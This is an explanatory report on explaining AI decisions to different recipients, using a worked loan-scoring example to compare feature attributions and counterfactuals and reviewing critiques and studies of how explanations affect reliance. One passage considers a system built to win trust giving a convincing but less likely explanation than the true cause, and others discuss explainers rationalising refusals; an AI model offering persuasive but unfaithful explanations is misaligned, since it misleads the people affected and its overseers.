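# Interactive explanation of AI decisions, fitted to the goals and preferences of the person who receives it

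## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and whom is it for?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An output may be a label on an image, a diagnosis or a refusal of credit, and researchers call any such output a decision. The person who receives an explanation is the explainee, and the person or system that gives it is the explainer. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) traces interest in explanation to the expert systems of the 1970s, early programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Machine learning made the problem harder. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) points out that a model may hold millions of interdependent values, and that perhaps nobody can fully follow how it decides. Much of XAI is therefore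 post hoc, meaning that it explains an output after the model has produced it, usually with a separate procedure.

### One refusal, worked through

Take a lender whose model is simple enough to check by hand. It uses two features of each applicant, yearly income and debt, both in tens of thousands of euros, and computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt.

The lender approves everyone who scores 2 or more. One applicant has an income of 3 (€30,000) and a debt of 2 (€20,000). She scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 1, and scores 5.

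A feature attribution measures how much each input feature raised or lowered the output relative to a baseline, commonly the average applicant. Her score is 5 points below the average applicant's. Her income is 1 lower, which at a weight of 2 takes 2 points off her score, and her debt is 1 higher, which at a weight of 3 takes off another 3. The attribution is therefore −2 for income and −3 for debt, so debt accounts for most of the shortfall.

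Changing the baseline can change which input is blamed for the refusal, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Take as the new baseline a person with an income of 2.5 and a debt of 1, who scores exactly 2 and gets the loan. Compared with that person, the applicant gains 1 point for her income and loses 3 for her debt, so her debt accounts for more than the whole shortfall of 2 points.

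A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in the input for the output to change. The applicant needs 2 more points. If her debt stays the same, an income higher by 1 (€10,000) is enough, since 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2. If her income stays the same, a debt lower by 0.67 (about €6,700) is enough. Any combination of a rise in income *a* and a cut in debt *b* with 2*a* + 3*b* ≥ 2 will also get her the loan. There are infinitely many of these, so somebody has to choose which ones to mention. The attribution leaves out the threshold and accounts for the 5 points between her and the average, rather than the 2 she needs.

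SHAP, LIME and saliency maps come up often in this literature. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes SHAP as splitting a single output into additive contributions, one for each feature. Applied to the lender's formula, with the average applicant as the baseline, SHAP returns the same −2 and −3. LIME fits a simpler model to the complex one near a single decision and presents the simpler model's weights. A saliency map colours an image to show which pixels influenced the output most.

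An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. With a formula this short, a faithful explanation is easy to give. But suppose the lender's real model also refused anyone with a debt above 1.5. Then "€10,000 more income would have been enough" would be false, and the applicant could raise their income by that much, apply again and be refused again. A simplified approximation of the model, fitted only to its scores, could easily miss such a rule.

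Mittelstadt and colleagues think that most XAI methods run this risk, because their output is closer to a scientific model than to an explanation. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know these limits, but a layperson who receives a local approximation of a credit model usually doesn't know where it fails. Approximations that give each feature a single fixed weight also can't express how features combine. For example, a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee, and if it has three wings it is presumably a bee that lost one. With two wings it may be a fly, but to be classified as a spider it needs both eight legs and no wings. An approximation is still useful to someone who knows its limits, and in one way better than an explanation of a single decision, because that person can use it to answer "what if" questions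 without help.

### The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor

Dhar and colleagues group the people around an AI system by what they know and what they want. Customers typically know little about lending or models, and want to understand or contest the decision made about them. Bankers know lending but not models, and use the output to support a decision. Auditors know something about both, and check for fairness, robustness and compliance. Developers know the model but little about lending, and want to find the model's faults.

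The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor could all ask about the same refusal. The applicant can use the counterfactuals or, if she suspects a mistake, the figures that the lender holds on her. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model this time, so what she might do by next year is of little use to him. It is more useful for him to know that she is 2 points short rather than 0.1, and that the formula does not account for the better-paid job she starts next month. The auditor can learn almost nothing from one refusal, and needs the weights, the threshold, the refusal rates for different groups, and some way to find out whether debt is a proxy for a characteristic that the lender may not lawfully use.

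As a starting point, Dhar and colleagues match counterfactuals to customers, bankers and auditors, and SHAP and LIME to developers and auditors. Their own worked case departs from this by using SHAP for a hospital clinician who receives an alert about a patient's risk of readmission, with the numbers redrawn as a ranked bar chart. They also note that a senior cardiologist and an overworked resident may need different things from the same alert, so a job title is at best a rough guide to which explanation a person needs.

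### Goal, outcome preference and explanation preference

A good deal of confusion about personalised explanation comes from the phrase "what the explainee wants", which can mean any of three things.

A *goal* is what the explainee wants to do with the explanation, such as decide, learn, contest or repair. The applicant may want to get the loan at her next attempt. Or she may want to show that the lender recorded her debt wrongly, in which case neither counterfactual helps her.

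An *outcome preference* is how much she values the possible results and how much she minds the actions that lead to them. Suppose her goal is the loan, and she could get it by either paying off €6,700 of debt or earning €10,000 more. Computer scientists call such a set of changes recourse. Paying off the debt involves less money, but she should still choose to earn more if she minds paying off a euro of debt more than one and a half times as much as she minds earning an extra euro. That may well be true of a nurse who has no savings but can pick up extra shifts, and it probably isn't true of someone with a second car to sell. Somebody else may care so little about the loan that neither option is worth the trouble.

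An *explanation preference* is about the form, length or content she likes best in the explanation itself. She might like a bar chart of −2 and −3, a single sentence about her debt, the whole formula, or a page where she can try out figures.

People who share a goal and like the same form of explanation can still prefer different changes to their circumstances. Two loan applicants may both want approval and like bar charts, while one would rather work longer hours and the other would rather sell the car. A system that has learned only that they like charts has no basis for choosing which change to suggest to each. The form they prefer can also fail to serve their goal, since a bar chart that compares them with the average leaves out the threshold they both need to reach.

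### An answer to somebody's question

That the right explanation depends on who asks is an older idea in philosophy. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. The physician puts it down to multiple haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a defective brake, and the civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. One cannot simply add these answers together. The planner holds the vehicle fixed and varies the road, and the carriage-builder does the reverse. (The two counterfactuals for the loan stand in the same relation: one holds debt fixed, the other income.)

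On van Fraassen's account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the context of the question supplies three things. The *topic* is the fact to be explained, such as a lender's refusal of an applicant. The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. The applicant may be asking why she was refused rather than approved, or why she was refused rather than her neighbour. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. She may want to know how her score was calculated, or why the lender weighs debt so heavily. Van Fraassen illustrates the contrast class with the story of Adam, where "because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he chose an apple rather than another fruit.

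The standard objection to this view is that it counts too much as explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon complained in 1987 that nothing constrains the relevance relation, so the positions of the stars could "explain" the date of a person's death. A defender can reply that accepted science rules out astral influence, but then most of the constraint comes from accepted science rather than from the view itself. The constraint is easier to state for a model's decision, at least where someone can inspect the model. The recipient's situation determines which question to answer, but the answer must be true of the model, so an explanation can suit its recipient and still be unfaithful.

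### How people explain things to each other

The computer scientist Tim Miller brought such ideas into XAI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He criticized XAI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The literature he surveyed describes explanations between people as contrastive, selective and social.

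*Contrastive* means that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, and Miller suggests that a system could then use the normal case, which for the loan would be the average applicant. That default is reasonable but may be wrong here, because a person who has just been refused a loan is more likely to be thinking of approval than of the average applicant. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that some why-questions, typically those that people ask out of curiosity, have no foil and are only about the fact.

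People are *selective* and pick one or two causes out of very many. One few-paragraph story of a fatal car accident contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People favour abnormal causes. For example, they say that the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, and leave out the oxygen in the air, which was just as necessary. An explainer would therefore mention the applicant's debt, which is twice the average, before her income. People also find statistics less satisfying than causes. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got about the same.

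These habits of selection are also biases. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. They favoured the single disease even when she supplied base rates that made the combination more likely, although the base rates weakened this preference. When Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested a song recommender, explanations that covered all the causes but got some wrong improved listeners' understanding of the system more than accurate explanations that left causes out, though they lowered trust. So people's habit of giving short explanations is weak evidence that short ones teach best.

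Explanation is social in that the explainer fits it to what the explainee already believes. In one experiment, Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Participants talked about the circumstances of the fight when the partner already knew about George's character, and about his character when the partner already knew the circumstances. The explainee's goals also affect which explanations seem good. Nadya Vasilyeva and colleagues gave people different tasks about the same organisms, such as sorting them into groups or finding the causes of their traits, and participants rated the kind of explanation that matched their task more highly. These ratings measured how good the explanations seemed to participants, not how well they then did the tasks.

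Nearly all of this evidence is about people explaining things to other people. Miller applies it to machines using an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human-like explanations from them. This is plausible, but a layperson's expectations may be a poor guide to what an auditor needs.

Miller also notes in his survey that explainer and explainee can have different goals. People explain to persuade or assign blame as well as to inform, and Miller allows that a system built to win trust might do better to give a convincing but less likely explanation than the true cause. He distinguishes explanation from *justification*, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. For example, "People with debts like yours often fall behind on their payments"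 may be a sound justification for refusing a loan. The lender wants the applicant to accept the refusal, while she wants the loan, and critics argue that post-hoc explanations mostly serve the lender's interests, even when they are faithful.

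## Why do critics say that explanations defend the output instead of helping the recipient?

A lender that sends an applicant reasons for a refusal may be trying to persuade her to accept it, giving good reasons for it, or rationalising it, which means deciding on one ground and afterwards offering another. People use the word "justify" for all three, but justification in Miller's sense is giving good reasons. In law, according to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a justification details why a decision is "right" and "just". Mittelstadt and colleagues worry that a decision-maker can combine persuasion and rationalisation by offering a seemingly rational basis for an otherwise unjustifiable decision, to nudge the recipient into not contesting it.

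Suppose the lender's model refuses the applicant because of her postcode, although her debt would have justified a refusal. A letter that cites the debt gives her a good reason, but it is a rationalisation because the debt did not produce the refusal. A letter that cites the postcode is faithful but will persuade nobody. Persuasion, good reasons and rationalisation also require different checks. One detects persuasion by looking for what the explainer left out, and judges whether a reason is good against a standard, such as lending law or the default rate among people with similar debts. Detecting rationalisation means testing the explanation's faithfulness, which is whether the stated reason produced the output.

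### Bluster and Prudence

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks the reader to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision, even when not confident of it, and then tells you why. Prudence hardly ever gives an opinion, but asks what you propose and offers evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. (The names alone may have decided that vote.)

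Miller likens current decision support to Bluster. He calls it recommendation-driven, meaning that the system proposes an answer and explains why it is right. He criticizes this as persuasion because of how contrastive explanations work. If the system recommends A and the user asks "Why A rather than B?", it gives evidence for A and against B. The user does not learn what evidence supports B. Nor does she learn how B compares with C, because every comparison includes A.

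Suppose the loan officer can refuse the loan, approve it or offer a smaller one. A system that recommends refusal can explain why refusal is better than each alternative. But the officer knows about the applicant's new job and has already decided not to refuse. He now has to choose between approval and the smaller loan, and the explanations don't compare those two.

Miller thinks the missing counter-evidence matters because good decision-makers look for it. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of anaesthesiology residents. Residents who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best decisions came from residents who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. These residents were testing their own conclusions, so the study does not directly show that people would gain as much from evidence against a machine's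 conclusion. Miller also expects recommendations to cause over-reliance and under-reliance, and to stop users from choosing which options get feedback. He proposes a tool that tests the user's own hypotheses instead.

The argument fits some explanations better than others. A feature attribution can show evidence against the output as well as for it, because each feature's contribution has a positive or negative sign. When the applicant was compared with the person who only just gets the loan, her income counted in her favour, which is evidence against the refusal. Miller himself lists feature importance among the techniques that could supply evidence for and against an option. So he objects to giving the answer first and the case for it second, and the same calculations could be used in a different arrangement.

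He also limits the claim to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, for which a person is accountable. He exempts verification, regulation and scientific discovery, and accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale. Even in a single decision, a user who agrees with the system can use an explanation to check that she agrees for similar reasons. The argument therefore applies to decision support, not to other uses of post-hoc methods. A developer who asks why the model ranked A above B, for example, wants exactly the answer that a contrastive explanation gives.

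Counter-evidence would not give the loan officer everything he needs either. Miller finds that none of five approaches to decision support, including his own, helps to establish how much the people affected care about the possible outcomes, which this report calls their outcome preferences.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Miller's argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider explainers who have a motive to persuade. They call a context cooperative if explainer and explainee want the same thing, as in debugging, science and, to a degree, medical diagnosis. Decisions about loans, job applications, university admissions and bail are adversarial. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation against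 it.

The bank can defend its decision without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's output generally has no single true reason, only different ways of summarising what the model does in similar cases. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference data the method compares the applicant with. Each of these choices can be reasonable and still change the explanation.

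They show this on small standard datasets. For one person and one income-prediction model, SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 features, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave the most weight to the ninth. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained the two models differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone rather than with her own group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. The loan applicant's change of baseline is a small example of this. Perhaps the worst result comes from breast cancer data, where the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

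Counterfactuals give the explainer even more choice over what to say. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual. All of them are true of the model, so a bank can persuade using only true statements. It can tell the applicant to earn more and leave out the counterfactual that would interest a discrimination lawyer. In an article for general readers, Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warn that a plausible explanation may make the decision impossible to contest and the developer untouchable.

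Critics argue that an outside examiner does not solve the problem. To check that the explanations match the decisions, she must be able to query the model. With that access, she would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data she chooses.

One reply is that a regulator could prescribe the method, settings and reference data for all lenders, much as accounting rules prescribe how to value a building. These choices would be partly arbitrary, but the bank would no longer make them. This would only partly help, because the bank would still choose its model, and the explanations vary with the model. The other reply is that testing decisions in bulk serves the examiner, while the applicant has one refusal and wants to know what to change. A counterfactual that the bank picked for its own convenience can still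 get her the loan if it is true and she can act on it. Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that local post-hoc explanations in adversarial contexts are "either trivial or harmful" is therefore too strong for applicants who want to know what to change, though it is more defensible for those who want to contest the refusal.

The ambiguity these critics describe affects every local post-hoc method, however it is used, but it does harm mainly where interests conflict. Decision support often avoids this harm because the parties are cooperative. The critics put a company that builds a skin-cancer tool and the doctors who will use it in this category.

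### Motivating and normative reasons

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) makes the charge of rationalisation most fully. It builds on a 2023 article by Babic and Cohen that, according to the later paper, called post-hoc explanation "fool's gold". The paper distinguishes a *motivating reason*, which moves someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the act. In its example, John fears that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. That motive explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

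Critics argue that an explanation of a model's decision should give a motivating reason, which LIME cannot do. Suppose a bank refuses Steve a loan. LIME gives him the weights of a linear model that would also have refused him. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a linear model can approximate a curve near one point but not everywhere. Steve has therefore received a rationalisation, not the motivating reason. He hasn't received a normative reason either, since fitting a line to a curve does not reliably track moral considerations. A patient who asks why he is so low in the queue for a kidney is in the same position. The critics think he should be told how his need, his chances of a successful transplant and his expected survival compare with other patients', and that his race played no part.

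Critics compare explanations that defend the output to a trial judge's opinion under appeal. The appellate judge reviews the reasons in the opinion and upholds the decision if they are sound, without trying to find out what actually led the trial judge to it.

The rationalisation argument is weaker than it seems. LIME's explanation of Steve's result describes the model near his case, as a tangent describes a curve near the point where it touches, so the different weights for Stacey show only that the model isn't linear. Steve's explanation is unfaithful if it is wrong near his case, for example if the model had a hidden rule about debts above 1.5 and LIME missed it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument: if a simpler account were completely faithful, the model would no longer be a black box, so any such account must be unfaithful or of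 unknown faithfulness. But an account can be correct without being complete. "With €10,000 more income the model would have approved her" can be exactly true even if nobody understands the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

It is also odd to ask a model for motives, since Babic and colleagues agree that it has none that are readily discernible. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that philosophers also speak of explanatory reasons, though they often class them with motivating ones. If John punches Peter over a betrayal, the betrayal is John's motivating reason, and his knowledge of it is an explanatory reason. A developer who wants to know what caused an output is looking for an explanatory reason, and can do so without assuming that the model has a point of view.

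The case for normative reasons is stronger. Babic and colleagues describe roughly who is owed a justification. Nobody needs one for each prediction of a high-frequency trading system, but someone to whom a hospital denies scarce treatment may have a right to one. For decisions in between, people might apply for a justification, much as they apply for an appeal. A duty to justify requires the powerful to state reasons that others can examine, and it treats the person who loses out with respect. But even good reasons can be used to persuade, and Babic and colleagues recognize that justifications can serve as "a sort of opiate for the masses".

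*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the main argument against stopping at normative reasons. A person can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but to do that she must know what the reasoning was. If the lender that decides by postcode sent her a letter citing her debt, the letter would survive the kind of appeal Babic and colleagues describe, and the lender would go on deciding by postcode. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, so they accept that causes sometimes matter. Buijsman attributes to Krishnan the reply that comparing outcomes across groups exposes discrimination without any explanation. That comparison would reveal the use of postcodes if it hurt a whole group, but it would not reveal a mistake about one applicant. Buijsman grants that current methods seldom provide the reasoning people need.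 He concludes that opaque systems should be used in roles where the human who decides can explain the decision without referring to the system.

One half of the argument applies more widely than the other. An approximation that really is a rationalisation is useless for every purpose, including audit. The demand for normative reasons concerns people affected by decisions, and a developer looking for a bug does not need such reasons.

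### One question out of seven

Even a faithful explanation from an honest explainer may answer something the recipient did not ask. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, imagine Alice, who finds an email that her filter has classed as spam. They list seven things she might reasonably ask:

- why the filter classed this email as spam
- how the filter distinguishes spam from other mail
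- what distinguishes the two in the data used to train it
- how the filter works
- whether it works like her old filter
- why it disagrees with her
- what spam is, in general

They then rule out all but one of the questions. XAI algorithms explain models, not the world, so they can't settle what spam is. They take the finished model as given, so they don't show how training produced the filter or, through it, this classification. Comparing the filter with the old one or with Alice gives a trivial answer, since a complex model almost never works the same way as another model or a person. The remaining question is how the filter distinguishes spam from other mail, and the algorithms help with the question about the training data only indirectly, by answering this one.

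More generally, the question is how to represent a model as a simple function of *interpreted attributes*, which people can understand and talk about. Whether an email contains the word "money" is an interpreted attribute, while a number used only in the computation is a technical one. Simplifying the model reduces its accuracy, and translating technical attributes into interpreted ones may be impossible, because there may be no word for what the model has detected.

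The count of one depends on reading Alice's "why" as a question about the process that created the filter, as Renftle and colleagues do. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) instead matches "Why" questions to feature importance, and questions about how to get a different result to counterfactuals. *Questioning the AI* (2020) likewise matches explanation methods to several types of question, including "Why not" and "What if". In van Fraassen's terms, the two sides disagree about the relevance relation. Alice probably wants to know which words in the email led to the filter's decision, and an attribution can show her. Calling "why does it disagree with me?" trivial is also too quick, because that is what the loan officer most needs to know. An attribution at least shows him whether the model used the facts he is relying on.

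The argument holds in a weaker form, because an explanation that starts from the output leaves out information a person needs to decide whether to rely on that output at all. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) compared the forms of explanation in research on language processing with a bank of users' questions. It found ten questions that these forms could not answer well, mostly about a system's limitations, its usefulness and what it can do. Eight more questions, such as where the data came from, need only ordinary documentation.

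Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman, who sorted 34 XAI systems from 2019 to 2021 by how much they helped users make sense of the AI. Most gave low-level support or were not interactive. Interactive adaptation contributed most to understanding but was used least. Current post-hoc methods are narrow in any use, but this hinders a developer less than it hinders Alice, because the developer can also look at the training data and run tests.

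### Explanations for people who are looking for faults

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that the field has mixed up two kinds of work. BLUE XAI is for lay users such as bank customers and patients. It deals with responsibility, law, trust and ethics, and its explanations have to be simple. RED XAI is for people who build, audit or study models, and its explanations have to be faithful but may be as complicated as necessary. The names come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it. Biecek and Samek say that recent surveys of the field mostly cover BLUE XAI and that RED XAI is neglected.

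They agree with Bordt and colleagues that there is no single true explanation. This lets a bank choose a convenient one, but the variety also gives useful information to an analyst looking for faults. They recommend comparing many models that perform equally well but behave differently, known as a Rashomon set after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one murder. If equally good models of Covid deaths treat age differently, the analyst learns that the data do not settle the role of age.

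Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism fits BLUE XAI, where an explanation can mask a model that does not work. Someone testing a model wants to discover its failures, and needs a faithful description of the model to do so. They add that even supposedly transparent models need such testing, since a model with as few as ten parameters is hard to analyse. This seems right, and it is the best general reply to the critics, because debugging and audit give nobody a reason to prefer a persuasive explanation to a true one. Bordt et al. and Afroogh et al. also accept post-hoc methods for debugging.

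However, it does little for the loan officer or the applicant. Miller rejects persuasion and wants to rebuild explanation around the person who makes the decision. Biecek and Samek would rather focus on tools for developers, and they doubt that all end users are willing or able to read explanations. But applicants have reasons to question models too. Biecek and Samek also expect that companies may keep RED methods secret as a competitive advantage. The people best able to question a model would then work for the company that sells it.

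### Explanations that lead to no action

Critics also say that explanations often neither persuade nor help, because people rarely act on them. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate and discard them. In one of its examples, a saliency map correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already seen the lesion, the map adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

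They blame the order in which researchers work, with methods first and purposes later. With the help of a language model, they classified 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and 11% included a user study. (On the 25 answers that they checked by hand, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time.)

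They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Thirteen (38.2%) could not integrate explanations into their workflows, and 15 (44.1%) struggled to communicate the results. The paper describes the audience for those results once as end users and once as decision-makers, but these are different groups. In a loan decision, for example, the applicant is an end user and the loan officer is a decision-maker. The share who did not know how to check an explanation's quality was also 44.1%. Just over half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because of the rigorous research behind it.

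With 34 respondents, each person accounts for almost three percentage points, so these figures show that the problems exist but not how common they are. They also do not support the claim that explanations rarely influence practice, since 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped at least moderately, mostly with tasks such as understanding data and debugging. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Both warnings are fair reasons to give the favourable answers less weight, but they do not show that the methods failed.

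The criticism applies to post-hoc methods in general when researchers offer them as useful to somebody. It does not apply to research on the insides of models that aims only at scientific understanding, and Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that understanding what a model does may itself be the goal. Biecek and Samek give the example of researchers who analysed AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, to test hypotheses about the game. An explanation that changed no decision could still succeed in such research, but not for the loan officer, who has a decision to make.

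## How can one tell whether an explanation helped the person who received it?

An explanation has helped the loan officer if he decides better with it than without it. To find out, researchers need cases with known outcomes and two similar groups of people, one that gets the explanation and one that doesn't. Such experiments are expensive, and a lot of research has measured something easier.

### Asking people what they think

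The easiest method is a questionnaire in which participants rate how satisfied they are with an explanation, how much they trust the system or how well they think they understand it. These ratings may predict whether people will keep using a system, but they are a weaker guide to what people do with its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the recommendations. Reported reliance tended to be lower among participants who used the underlying evidence and higher among those who used the AI's explanations.

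People can also rate a misleading explanation higher than an honest one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani on a biased model. Participants trusted the model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

### Asking people to predict the model

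In another common test, participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output. People who do well at this have learned something about the model, which may be all that a developer wants. But the loan officer could predict every refusal and still not know which refusals were mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues call such a test a proxy task, because it stands in for the decision that people would have to make.

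One study used the same 24 photographs of meals for a proxy task and a real decision task. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal, and was right 75% of the time. One explanation format showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants who got explanations saw each format for half of the meals.

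In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time, whether the AI showed examples or listed ingredients. Most preferred the AI that showed examples (62%) and trusted it more (58%). In the real task, people judged the meals themselves. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and only 48% of the time with ingredients. The proxy task would not have revealed this difference to a designer, and relying on ratings from the real task would have led to the format that made errors harder to catch.

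Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when they only have to judge a meal, they can skip it and accept the recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while judging the meals, 8 preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. The evidence for this is weak because the group was small and mostly graduate students, but the main results held when the researchers repeated both experiments.

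### Accuracy, and compared with what

An alternative is to count correct decisions, but this requires a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. In the real task, people were right 46% of the time without any AI, 68% when they saw only its answer, and 74% when they also saw explanations. Comparing only the first and last groups would attribute the whole 28-point gain to explanations, although 22 points came from the answer alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that the AI's predictions generally improved people's decisions, while explanations had no clear further benefit. Without a group that saw only predictions, the researchers would have concluded that explanations worked. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects within each decision by revealing the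 prediction and the explanation in stages.

Even with explanations, participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study did no better than the AI would have done alone. Their starting accuracy was also very low, given that people can get half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish confident decisions from guesses. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, takes confidence into account by grading stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the loan officer gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying, his score for that case is 0.04 if she repays and 0.64 if she defaults.

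The Brier score is a proper score, which means that people get the best expected score, in this case the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. A loan officer who thinks the chance of repayment is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if he says so, 0.25 if he says 50% and 0.30 if he says 100%. However, the Brier score does not measure the consequences of the decision. If a bank lends only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, an explanation that moves the officer from 60% to 80% for someone who would repay improves his score from 0.16 to 0.04, but he still rejects her because his estimate is below the bank's threshold.

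### Counting right and wrong reliance

Accuracy and the Brier score do not show whether a person followed the system at the right times. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found 13 studies that measured over-reliance and 8 that measured under-reliance.

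Suppose the loan officer decides 100 past cases, sees the AI's advice on each one and decides again.

| His first decision | The AI's advice | Cases | What he does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | Keeps his decision every time |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12, keeps his decision in 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Keeps his decision in 9, switches in 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps his decision every time |

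Alone, he was right 70 times, and the AI was right 75 times. His final decisions were right 76 times (55 + 12 + 9). He ended up agreeing with the AI in 16 of the 25 cases where its advice was wrong, so his over-reliance is 64%. He rejected its advice in 8 of the 75 cases where it was right, so his under-reliance is 11%.

The 64% exaggerates the AI's influence, because in 10 of those 16 cases he had made the same mistake before he saw the advice. As a comparison of definitions in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes clear, the traditional measure counts such cases as over-reliance anyway. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that leave them out. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

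- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) takes the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the person switched. For the loan officer it is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) takes the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and gives the share in which the person stood firm. For the loan officer it is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6.

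Now add an explanation to each piece of advice, and suppose that the officer switches in 16 of the 20 cases where he should and in 9 of the 15 where he shouldn't. RAIR rises to 0.8, RSR falls to 0.4, and he is right 77 times instead of 76. He is no better at telling good advice from bad, though. Before, he was 20 percentage points more likely to switch to right advice than to wrong advice (60% against 40%), and the gap is still 20 points (80% against 60%). He simply gives way more often, which pays because the AI is right in most of their disagreements. (Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has measures that separate a better eye from a greater readiness to say yes.)

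*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two ratios by dividing the rate at which people accept right advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. For the officer, this number falls from 1.5 to 1.33 when he gets explanations, while his accuracy rises. A researcher could report the same result as an improvement or a decline, so publishing all four rows of the table is safer.

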